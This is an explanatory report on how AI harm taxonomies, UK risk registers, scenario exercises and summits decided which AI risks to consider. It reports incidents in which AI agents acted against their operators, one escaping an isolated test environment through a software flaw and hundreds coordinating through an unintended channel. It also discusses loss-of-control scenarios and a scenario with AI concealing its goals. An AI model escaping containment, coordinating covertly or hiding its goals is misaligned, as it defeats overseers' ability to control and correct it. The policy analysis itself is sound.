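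For the 2021 conference, the organisers replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society. Ashurst and colleagues think one year, with little guidance, was too short to judge what the statements could have achieved. The results do show that researchers in 2020 thought of privacy and bias much more readily than jobs and misinformation.

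### DeepMind's 21 risks

Researchers at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, began compiling a more systematic list in autumn 2020. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas.

| Area | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Models work less well for some social groups |
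| Information hazards | 3 | Models leak private information |
| Misinformation harms | 3 | Users act on bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Criminals run more convincing scams |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users rely too much on human-like systems |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Automation makes jobs worse and increases inequality |

A shorter version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), explains how they compiled the list. DeepMind researchers from several disciplines first held workshops and discussions to try to foresee risks. They then looked for gaps using academic literature, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. This order makes sense given the experiments on people's own lists, because the researchers proposed risks before consulting other people's. But only DeepMind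 researchers took part in the workshops, and the perspectives of people affected by language models came only from what others had written. The team said that future work should include more perspectives.

The 2021 report excluded harms from training models, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, and risks that depend on combining language with images. It also left out risks that would require capabilities several years away, including superintelligence. Because of the exclusion of images, the list did not cover fake sexual pictures, which had already fitted poorly into the Oxford domains.

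The 2021 report by Weidinger and colleagues listed over-reliance on human-like chatbots as a risk. They imagined an anxious user who asks for therapy or a friend, and a chatbot that falsely claims to be a qualified therapist. They warned that users might credit such a system with empathy and trust it too much, and they expected language models to make "companionship agents" more lifelike. They also said conversational systems might encourage excessive use, as video recommendation systems had. Elsewhere in the report, they described a test in which a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 agreed that a fictitious patient should kill themselves.

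Emotional dependence is not among the 21 headings, however. The over-reliance heading mostly covers misplaced trust, in which someone thinks a chatbot is more capable than it is. A person who knows that a companion chatbot is only a program but neglects friends to talk to it has a different problem.

Both versions classed over-reliance as "anticipated", meaning that nobody had yet observed it in language models. In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues fully discussed the evidence and remedies for observed risks, but only outlined the anticipated ones. For over-reliance, they gave a paragraph of warning and some general advice on filtering outputs and designing products carefully. They also set aside risks specific to particular applications, and gave psychotherapy chatbots as their example. Developers could have known about over-reliance by December 2021, but they would have found little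 in the taxonomy about how to prevent it.

*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls harm taxonomies "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for assessing a particular product. For example, false information may be a high risk when a user asks about politics but a low one when the user wants help with a story.

### A taxonomy built from published research

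Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) also worked mostly at a single company, Google, but they started from the literature. For *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, they reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types with 20 sub-types. They called these harms sociotechnical because technology and social conditions produce them together.

- Representational harms reinforce unjust beliefs about social groups, for example through stereotypes.
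- Allocative harms deny people resources or opportunities, such as housing or welfare benefits.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, as when speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers.
- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or a person's sense of self, and include stalking, loss of privacy and poorer health.
- Societal harms include misinformation, damage to democracy, job losses and pollution.

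This taxonomy covers all kinds of algorithmic systems, so it can include programs that score benefit claims as well as chatbots. It includes sexual images made without consent, under "technology-facilitated violence", but has no sub-type for biological weapons or for losing control of an AI system. Its sub-type "loss of agency or control" refers to people losing control over their own lives, for instance when an algorithm profiles them and they can't contest its decision. Two committees could therefore both list "loss of control" and mean different things.

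The search method used by Shelby and colleagues favoured harms that researchers already discussed. They included "allocative harm" and "representational harm" among their eight initial search terms because those ideas dominated the field, and both became main categories. The review also concentrated on academic publications, and they acknowledge that it missed the work of community campaigners and mainly reflected European and Western views.

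The number of sub-types does not match the variety of harms in the literature either. Shelby and colleagues condensed 35 kinds of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harm into 11 sub-types, but condensed 134 kinds of interpersonal and societal harm into only nine. Research on partition dependence suggests that people start by giving every sub-type equal weight. Here, that would give the first group 55% of the total, although it supplied only 21% of the kinds of harm recorded. Neither figure is the right weight, because counting kinds of harm does not measure their severity, but the difference shows how much the grouping can affect the weights.

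Shelby and colleagues warned that without continued reflection their taxonomy could "divert attention away from other possible harms". They also thought a structured list could limit its users' imagination, even though it made them less dependent on the views of whoever was in the room.

### Categories still in use in 2026

Many of these categories remain in use. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of published AI risks, has close versions of all six DeepMind areas and adds a seventh for the safety of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from malfunctions and adds a third group for wider effects on society, which is close to the division Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted. Cyberattacks, the core of the Oxford workshop's digital domain, appear in Meta's frontier framework.

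Privacy and bias have become less prominent since 2020, as their removal from the international report's 2026 edition shows, while biological weapons have become more prominent. Neither taxonomy gave biological weapons a heading, but Meta's framework also covers them.

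## National risk registers and the split between sudden and slow risks, 2023 to 2026

Researchers could list a harm in the early taxonomies without having to prepare for it. When a government adds a risk to its national register, however, a department has to describe the emergency, and hospitals, councils and police forces have to plan for it. In the United Kingdom, AI has featured in the National Risk Register since 2023, apparently without ever getting its own entry.

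The register is the public version of the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document for officials and local emergency planners. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, the 2023 edition covered 89 risks and was based on an assessment that drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data.

### How a risk gets its score

Officials first ask departments, scientists, companies and universities to suggest risks. The Cabinet Office wants a representative range and doesn't try to capture every risk.

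The department responsible for a risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity for several weeks. The scores apply to that scenario, not to flooding in general.

For accidents and natural hazards, the department uses data and models to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in five years. For malicious acts, officials estimate the chance over two years by combining judgements of whether anyone intends such an attack, whether they could carry it out, and how vulnerable the target is. In both cases, the percentage is converted to a score from 1 to 5.

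| Likelihood score | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials also rate the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and security, and combine the ratings into one overall score. Review panels then challenge the results. The final chart plots each risk by likelihood and impact, so planners can compare a heatwave with a terrorist attack.

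Each likelihood band covers chances about five times as high as the band below. Bands this wide suit a method with so much uncertainty, but a risk can become several times more likely without its score changing.

### Why slow risks left the register

The 2020 register included both chronic and acute risks. Officials dropped the chronic ones from the classified assessment in 2022 and from the public register in 2023. The Cabinet Office said it wanted the register to be as usable as possible for emergency planners. Governments mostly deal with chronic risks by changing policy, while acute risks may need an emergency response, so the distinction suits the register's readers.

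Risks stayed on the register or left it regardless of how much harm they caused. Serious and organised crime left even though the Cabinet Office puts its cost to the UK at £37 billion a year or more. Resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, which causes an estimated 7,600 deaths a year in the UK, also became ineligible. In the imaginary ministry, the same kind of filter removed faulty triage advice from consideration.

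AI first appeared in the register in the 2023 edition, according to Tech Monitor, just as this filter took effect. The Cabinet Office listed AI as an example of a chronic risk but acknowledged that its effects could be both chronic and acute. The harms it mentioned were more misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. As a response, it cited the coming summit at Bletchley and a promised central team to monitor AI risks.

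Officials classified a risk with both slow and sudden forms as chronic. They were still designing the process for assessing chronic risks, and its results did not appear until July 2025.

### AI in the Chronic Risks Analysis

UK officials and government scientists produced the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which covers 26 risks, from climate change to plant pests. They decided that probability scores work poorly for problems that are continuous and affect one another. They reviewed the literature, imagined possible futures using existing government scenarios or workshops, and mapped how the risks could interact. For each risk, including AI, they described the current evidence, some vulnerabilities, examples of countermeasures and what might happen next.

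This approach avoids giving a precise number to something nobody can measure, but a minister can't use it to compare AI with floods or plant pests when deciding what to fund first. The examples of countermeasures don't help with that decision either because, according to the analysis, they may not represent current policy.

The assessment of AI concentrates on frontier models, but most of the harms it describes would have been familiar to the DeepMind and Google researchers who compiled the earlier taxonomies. These harms include biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses and greater energy use. The assessment also warns that a few technology companies could gain more power and countries could enter an AI arms race. It links AI to two acute risks, because AI could help attackers carry out cyber attacks or design biological weapons.

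The AI assessment in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* does not list loss of control among the harms, although its definition of the problem refers to AI advancing faster than safety measures. When an MP asked about loss of control, Dan Jarvis cited both the analysis and the science department's register, but only the register can support the government's defence on that risk.

Another omission in the analysis is more open. End-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and recipient from reading a message, is on the list of 26 risks without an assessment, with a note that the government is still reviewing the subject. Readers can therefore ask when the government will assess it.

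### AI as a cause of other risks in 2026

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July. It contains 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, making 95 in all. Defence Online (2026) counted seven additions. The UK Government's guide to the register describes new entries for:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a failure of digital systems like the global IT outage of July 2024
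- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- interference in democracy
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas network

None of these is a standalone AI risk. The guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, so AI appears to have no entry of its own.

AI comes into the register through other entries instead. Each time officials update the register, departments must show how chronic risks could cause, interact with or worsen the acute risks they own. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyber attacks, making them faster and letting less skilled people launch them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new entry on democracy covers deteriorating online information, which AI could also worsen.

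This is a sensible way to handle AI for many purposes. A water company has to restore the supply whether a person or an AI system wrote the malicious code. But the method makes it hard to see how much danger AI adds overall, partly because the likelihood bands are so wide.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the register contains ten kinds of cyber attack, each with a 6% chance of happening within two years, and that AI doubles each chance to 12%. All ten score 4 both before and after, so none of them moves on the chart. But if the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one rises from 46% to 72%. The register would not show this combined increase even if ten departments each reported their own risk accurately.

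A single entry for AI-enabled attacks would make that increase visible, but planners might then count the same attack twice. Officials could avoid this by publishing an estimate of AI's total effect alongside the register instead of adding an entry.

### The unpublished AI Risk Register

The science department set up the Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to maintain a register devoted to AI. In principle, this solves the problem of AI risks being scattered across other entries. The register covers risks to national security, the economy and society, and can include both sudden and slow harms.

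Statements recorded on the website Parallel Parliament show that ministers promised to publish the register, then became vaguer about publication. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks it contained. The government replied that publication would begin that spring but gave no number. By September 2024 a new government was in office, and the minister Feryal Clark said the register helped officials track and reduce risks, but she did not mention publication. In December Lord Vallance, another minister, said the government was considering "how best to engage the wider public". No part of the register appears to have become public since.

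The secrecy makes the government's defence of its national register hard to check. Parallel Parliament quotes Jarvis saying that the AI register covers "the full spectrum of AI risks". Outsiders cannot tell whether loss of control gets one line or a detailed scenario, which department would lead the response, or how officials rate it against job losses. They also cannot point out missing harms. Vallance described the team as a mix of policymakers and AI experts, and people with that background could easily overlook what a nurse or a welfare adviser would notice.

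There are good reasons to keep some of the AI register secret. An entry explaining how an AI system could disable a hospital network might help an attacker, and officials may be franker about weak defences in a private document. But the national register raises the same problem. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office grouped its most sensitive risks and published the average score for each group. It left out sensitive details in a small number of cases and released most of the rest. The government could publish the AI register in the same way, or at least its headings and the department responsible for each.

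Knowing who is responsible for each risk became more urgent in 2026, when the government abolished the science department. Its work went to two other departments and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. A reorganisation like this can easily leave a risk without an owner. If the register were public, MPs could check that every risk had a new owner.

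### The case for a loss-of-control scenario

In October 2025 the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said the service needed to consider "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems". In a briefing for a debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts did not think existing systems could undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant risk.

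Several incidents in the summer of 2026 made the question more urgent. In September, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that AI agents had acted in ways their operators did not intend during work at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (Narayan 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). One agent broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel that nobody had meant to give them.

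All the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them. They fell well short of a full loss of control, but planners in other fields would study near misses like these closely.

The government's distinction between acute and chronic risks is a good argument for adding a scenario. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and that the response will require new expertise and capabilities. Such an incident would need an emergency response, which makes it acute, even if AI's effects on jobs and politics are chronic.

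The need for new capabilities also weakens the usual defence of a selective register, that planners prepare for common consequences whatever their cause. Generators and emergency crews would help in a blackout caused by an AI agent, but somebody would also have to find the agent and stop it, possibly on computers in another country. The government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study such incidents. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND's 2025 report recommended agreed criteria for detecting a loss of control, clear procedures for raising the alarm, and containment measures that developers prepare in advance.

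A register can include a risk that has no precedent. The 2026 register includes a pandemic caused by "disease X", a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials give it the highest impact score and a likelihood between 5% and 25%, assuming that up to half the population develops symptoms. They can draw on past pandemics, but for loss of control they would have to rely on laboratory incidents and expert opinion, which are much weaker grounds for a percentage.

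Officials would also have to decide whether to treat the risk as an accident or a malicious act. If nobody intends the harm, it looks like an accident, and the department should estimate its likelihood over five years, with very little data. The test for malicious acts has some advantages, because officials can assess an AI system's capabilities and the weaknesses of its targets. But it covers only two years and also requires them to judge intent, which is hard to do for a machine.

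The choice between two and five years makes a large difference. Narayan cited tests by the AI Security Institute of how long a cyber task can be before frontier models stop completing it reliably. Since late 2024, that limit had doubled every five months. If that continued, models would complete tasks about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. An official asked for a five-year estimate would then be judging systems very unlike today's.

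Campaigners sometimes avoid the problem by arguing that even a small chance is enough to justify action. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. That figure is a threshold for action, not an estimate of the actual chance, but it is high for the register, whose lowest band covers risks below 0.2%. Officials could therefore include loss of control even if they thought it very unlikely, provided they could agree on a rough range for its probability.

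A more promising approach would be to assess how prepared the country is for an event, as well as how likely the event is. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended this for acute risks after the 2023 register came out. It wanted officials to assess existing safeguards, crisis plans and how quickly an emergency would develop. Officials could run an exercise to measure how long it takes to identify a rogue AI agent and cut off its access to computers. The result would be useful even to people who disagree completely about the odds.

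The UK government has started to prepare for loss of control of AI, though the risk has no entry of its own in the national risk register. In early 2026 an MP asked how departments coordinated their preparations for it. The reply, on Parallel Parliament, listed research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, but did not name a system for coordinating departments. In September Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents.

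A month later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm. The government was also considering how a cyber security bill could improve protection against loss of control and whether organisations should report near misses. Narayan mentioned neither the national register nor the AI register in these statements. The summer's incidents seem to have sped up the work more than either register did.

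This suggests that ministers may act on a risk even if it isn't on the register. An entry would still help local planners and infrastructure companies, who use the register to decide which emergencies to prepare for and cannot see whatever loss-of-control scenario the AI register contains.

### The limits of a single pandemic scenario

The UK's experience with Covid-19 shows that a prominent place on the register does not guarantee good preparation. A pandemic had been among the country's most serious recognised risks for years, but the reasonable worst-case scenario was an influenza-like illness. The Cabinet Office explains that planners expected an influenza plan to work fairly well for other airborne diseases, because those also spread quickly and there are few immediate ways to stop them.

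In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised the reliance on a single scenario and found that planners had focused on coping with a disease's effects and thought too little about preventing its spread. It recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. By then officials had replaced the influenza scenario with a more general one and added measures of impact, such as the government's ability to deliver services.

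In this case, the framing limited the scope of a single entry. Because pandemics were on the list, it may have been harder to notice that planners had considered only one type. The SARS outbreak of 2003 had already shown that a coronavirus could spread between countries, so a second scenario would not have been hard to imagine.

Officials could repeat the mistake with AI if they wrote a single scenario about an agent that escapes from a laboratory. The House of Lords Library distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive form, in which people stop supervising AI systems properly because the systems' decisions are too fast or complex, or because people trust them too much. Containing an escaped agent might mean shutting down computers, but if a hospital depended on an AI system that nobody understood, shutting it down could make the emergency worse.

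The Cabinet Office's existing method could include both sudden and slow AI risks. It allows extra scenarios when they would have very different effects or require different plans, which is why coastal, river and surface-water floods have separate entries. Two AI scenarios would create more work for planners, but they would also prevent a plan for the sudden risk from being treated as preparation for the slow one.

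### A longer horizon in the United States

Other countries have chosen different emerging risks to examine. The OECD's *Implementing the framework on management of emerging critical risks* compares how well developed the arrangements for managing such risks are in Israel, Ireland, South Korea and the United States. This kind of comparison can show whether a government has a reliable process for spotting new risks, but not whether the resulting list includes the right AI harms, since a careful process can still start from a narrow question.

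One US national assessment addresses a different question from the UK's. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security to examine threats that could seriously damage human civilisation over the next 30 years, including those from emerging technologies. RAND's 2024 assessment for the department covered six threats: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts.

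With a 30-year horizon, officials can consider AI systems that do not exist yet, without first deciding whether the danger is sudden or slow. But the threshold for severity is very high. A wave of AI-enabled fraud or the wrongful refusal of benefits to thousands of people would never meet it, although the British analysis of chronic risks can include both.

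## Scenario exercises and open-ended workshops, 2023 to 2026

Officials can write a scenario without saying how likely it is, so they can include AI harms that a national register would leave out for lack of data. They can also show how several slow changes might combine. But whoever chooses the setting and plot also decides which harms the scenario can include.

### The UK government's five AI futures

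*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) contains five scenarios for 2030 that the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) developed for the Bletchley summit of November 2023. More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed. GO-Science started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

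GO-Science turned each of these into an axis with an extreme outcome at either end. For example, at one end of the access axis a few large companies control AI, and at the other many start-ups and open-source developers share it. Two outcomes on each of five axes give 32 possible futures. GO-Science removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13, and used a vote among experts to help choose the final five. It then scored each of the five from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every axis.

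| Scenario | Open access | Safety | Capability | Global cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so officials can't use the set to explore a world in which governments work closely together. The two scenarios with open access also score only 1 and 2 for safety, while the three in which a few companies control AI score 4 or 5. An official who saw only these five might conclude that open models are always dangerous and company control is always fairly safe. That may be true, but the pattern comes from the choice of scenarios, so it isn't evidence for that conclusion.

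GO-Science deliberately left new UK government policy out of its scenarios so that officials could test their own ideas against each one, though it acknowledged that a government was very unlikely to do nothing until 2030. It also left out largely benign futures. These are sensible choices for a stress test, since officials can't test a policy that a scenario already includes.

A research company then presented the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who each attended two workshops. They worried about mass unemployment, more sophisticated crime, gains being shared unfairly and the loss of social connections. None of the five axes covered relationships between people, and the participants raised the subject only after the scenarios had been written. GO-Science said that it had worked quickly and might have missed some perspectives, and in a companion paper it thanked more than 50 experts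 for contributing, "often with unreasonable deadlines".

GO-Science's update, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), keeps the five axes with small changes and makes job losses a sixth. It adds a more hopeful scenario in which allies agree on safety standards. It also no longer links company control with safety. In the Take-Off scenario, the United States controls access to the leading systems, but those systems have concealed goals and a great deal of power over critical services.

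GO-Science acknowledges that the new axes still don't focus on effects on society, and suggests that policymakers explore subjects such as loneliness and job quality themselves. The stories do include some of these effects. In Slow Burn, where AI progress slows, many young people depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance, and have less motivation to form human relationships.

Writing out a whole future can therefore bring in a harm that the axes don't include. The writers may not have foreseen this harm, since by 2026 GO-Science could already cite several high-profile cases of people being harmed after turning to AI for emotional support.

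Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes in the foreword to the update that officials across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. She gives no example of a policy that changed as a result, so it is hard to tell whether the scenarios have affected decisions.

### A single detailed story

*The AI 2027 Report* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents one story as a "best guess". The story runs month by month from the summer of 2025 and can end in human extinction if people make the wrong choices. The report predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Its sources include trends in AI progress, comments from experts, and wargames, in which players take roles such as a government or a company and respond to events as they unfold.

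Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, used to work at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists his colleagues, including a top-ranked forecaster, an investor, the former head of a group that advised US policymakers, and a student who specialises in AI hardware. They know AI companies and forecasting well, and their plot depends on how fast the companies advance and whether people stay in control. Harms from ordinary uses of AI, such as wrongly refused benefits, have little effect on the ending.

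The narrow focus carried over into the debate that followed. The authors invited critics to bet against them. AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo founded, reports on the offers in *AI 2027*, its round-up of reactions. Most were about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, meaning a period when AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. In GO-Science's terms, most of the argument was about the capability axis.

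One advantage of a single forecast is that events can prove it wrong. In one of the bets, the authors win $100 if AI reaches their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028 and lose $100 otherwise. GO-Science declined to estimate how likely its 2026 scenarios are, so nobody can show that it misjudged the odds.

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to check but less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Readers may still find the detailed story more convincing than a bare warning that AI could become dangerous, because each step seems to explain the next.

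Inference Magazine's review *AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that grew out of the culture of AI laboratories. Ministry officials who treat the story as a forecast may prepare for that future alone, whereas treating it as an illustration would still require them to ask what else could happen.

The think tank CFG tried to combine the two approaches by writing five scenarios with year-by-year storylines and several possible endings. The scenarios differ in the speed of AI progress and in how concentrated AI development is. This gives readers more futures to consider than one story does. But both factors concern how companies and countries build AI, so the set is not designed to compare different ways of using it.

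### Who writes the stories

In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked 156 members of the public living in European Union countries to write scenarios. The participants were 52 news consumers, 52 technology developers, and 52 content creators, such as journalists and copywriters. Each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. The researchers removed stories that were off topic or seemed to be written by a chatbot, which left 119.

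All three groups wrote about job losses, misinformation and political polarisation. Some harms came from only one group.

| Group | Stories | Examples of harms that only this group raised |
|---|---|---|
| News consumers | 35 | Mental harm, tiring of the news, copyright problems |
| Content creators | 41 | Blurring of journalism and advertising, information chaos |
| Technology developers | 43 | Loss of control over AI, hacking, limits on free expression |

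News consumers raised most of the harms to well-being, and the other two groups barely mentioned them. A workshop of developers and journalists could therefore have missed many of these harms. However, people's concerns did not always match their jobs. News consumers included copyright problems in their stories but content creators did not, even though content creators have more to lose when an AI company uses someone's work without permission.

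Some of these differences may be due to chance. If 3% of people in every group would think of a particular harm, a group of 40 has about a 30% chance of producing no story that mentions it. Kieslich and colleagues also told each participant to choose a main character from their own group, so the instructions differed slightly between groups. A developer who had to write about a developer may have found it harder to bring in a reader's depression. The sample was also less varied than the three groups suggest, since 106 of the 119 writers were white and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree.

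Participants wrote alone, so no one's idea could get lost in a discussion, as often happened in the experiments on group decisions. The study shows that different people name different harms. But it had no comparison group of experts or of people who simply wrote a list, so it does not show whether writing a story helps people name more harms.

A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), collected stories about personal chatbots from 106 people in the United States. Writers could describe good effects, bad ones or both. Forty stories included harm to individuals and 26 included harm to society, while 47 included benefits to individuals and only five included benefits to society.

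Several writers imagined users who became too dependent on a chatbot and ended up isolated from other people. DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy had no heading for this kind of dependence. Other writers described companionship as a benefit, with chatbots helping people through depression. A list with separate columns for harms and benefits could easily hide that both come from the same product.

Kieslich and colleagues also looked for differences between groups. Of the stories by white participants, 59% described something undesirable, compared with 44% of those by other participants, and this was the only statistically significant difference. They tested nine characteristics in each of two models. With 18 tests, about one result would look significant by chance, so they seem right to treat the finding as exploratory.

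Researchers can also narrow the results after a wide range of people have contributed. For *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), lay participants read a story about a harm from generative AI in the media and suggested who could prevent it, and how. Some ideas would not take the form of a policy, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI-generated content. The researchers discussed these ideas separately but left them out of the next stage of the study.

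*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a language model to write stories about harm and then rewrite them as if a law had passed. One such law required publishers to provide tools for identifying AI-generated articles. This at least connects a harm to a possible response, though only in fiction. None of these studies followed a regulator or a company to find out whether it used the results.

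### Prompts for harms that technical tests miss

Some researchers have built tools that prompt people to think of harms. An early example is AHA! ("Anticipating Harms of AI"). According to Kieslich and colleagues, a developer first describes how an organisation will use an AI system and defines the possible risks, and the tool then helps to map who could be affected and how. The result depends on that first description, so a developer who doesn't expect lonely teenagers to use a homework assistant may leave that use out.

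Government Communications, the UK civil service's communications profession, uses a simpler method in *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025). Its staff had built Assist, a generative AI tool that people in more than 200 government organisations use. They wanted to find harms that arise when well-meaning people use such a tool at work, and they wrote sets of questions in six categories:

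- **Quality assurance:** Will staff be too short of time to check the tool's output?
- **Task-tool mismatch:** Could people use it for something it does badly?
- **Perceptions, emotions and signalling:** Could staff see it as a threat to their jobs?
- **Workflow and organisational challenges:** Could it take over the easy tasks and leave people with only tiring ones?
- **Ethics:** Could it make existing discrimination worse?
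- **Human connection and technological overreliance:** How would vulnerable people cope if there were fewer staff to talk to?

Testing the model would not answer most of these questions. In one of the toolkit's examples, an organisation uses AI to automate all the routine work of an employee called Marco so that he can concentrate on complex tasks. The routine work had given him a rest, and without it he and his colleagues become exhausted and less productive. The AI tool works as intended, so better training data or stricter filters would not help.

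The Assist team interviewed users, studied samples of their requests and held workshops, and identified more than 100 possible risks. It ranked them by likelihood and severity and kept 33 as priorities. Each risk category had a team member responsible for it, and the team met for 45 minutes every fortnight to review the risks, dropping some that had not materialised and adding new ones. It also introduced mandatory training, ready-made prompts for common tasks and briefings for senior leaders.

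By this account, an institution listed harms, assigned them to people and acted on them, which is more than the public evidence shows for GO-Science's scenarios. But the account is the team's own and gives no figures showing that errors or exhaustion became less common. The team also used several methods at once, so the total of 100 doesn't show how many risks the questions added.

The questions also have limits. Government Communications advises teams to start once they have identified a clear business need for an AI tool, so the decision to use AI has largely been made. Teams then consider how the risks in each category could threaten the tool's success. One question is whether technology might draw support away from a better non-technological solution, but a team that has already built a tool would find it awkward to answer yes.

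### An expert workshop on technical research

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They came from AI companies, universities, governments and civil society. The organisers limited the discussion to technical research on general-purpose AI and excluded research on AI policy (Casper and Mindermann, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*).

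The organisers sent participants a draft based on the previous year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, and other lists of research priorities, then revised it over several rounds of comments. The organisers wanted the document to set out points of broad agreement. This is a good way to find priorities that rival companies and countries can support, but it makes new or disputed concerns less likely to appear in the final document.

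The agenda widened in response to events. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. Incidents of misuse and malfunction then increased, and the organisers concluded that prevention was not enough. For 2026 they added a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers monitoring, preparing for failures and responding to them.

The new edition also covers suicides and other incidents in which chatbots confirmed vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. Because the workshop was about technical research, the proposed responses are mostly things researchers can build or measure, such as tests for models that reinforce harmful beliefs, trials of the effects on mental health, and monitoring to identify vulnerable users. A workshop on consumer law might have proposed age limits or compensation in response to the same deaths.

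A summary for policymakers groups the priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is about job losses or the concentration of power. Even the area called "AI agents in the economy" deals with making agents reliable and secure enough for businesses to adopt. These omissions follow from the question the organisers asked and would be blind spots only if nobody else were working on those subjects.

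The question's limits matter more for harms the document does include. On child sexual abuse images and fake nude pictures, Casper and Mindermann describe the science as comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Policy research would address how to create those incentives, but the organisers had excluded it.

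## Summit agendas from Bletchley to New Delhi, 2023 to 2026

The Singapore organisers left policy to others. Governments had been discussing it at summits since November 2023, and by February 2026 they had held four, in England, South Korea, France and India. Each host chose the subject, and each summit ended with at least one agreed text, so readers can compare what governments were willing to put in writing under different hosts.

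### How the UK set the scope for Bletchley

The UK government's introductory guide to the first summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the subject to frontier AI and a few specialised systems with dangerous abilities. Within that scope, the organisers chose to concentrate on two kinds of risk, misuse (such as using a model to help carry out a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control.

The guide also listed the risks the organisers were leaving out: misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation. They argued that others were already dealing with these, including the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 process begun in Hiroshima and national governments. Dan Jarvis later made a similar argument about the UK's risk register, but in 2023 the government named the other forums, so outsiders could check what they did. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights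 and democracy for signature in September 2024, while the OECD's principles and the G7's code of conduct are voluntary.

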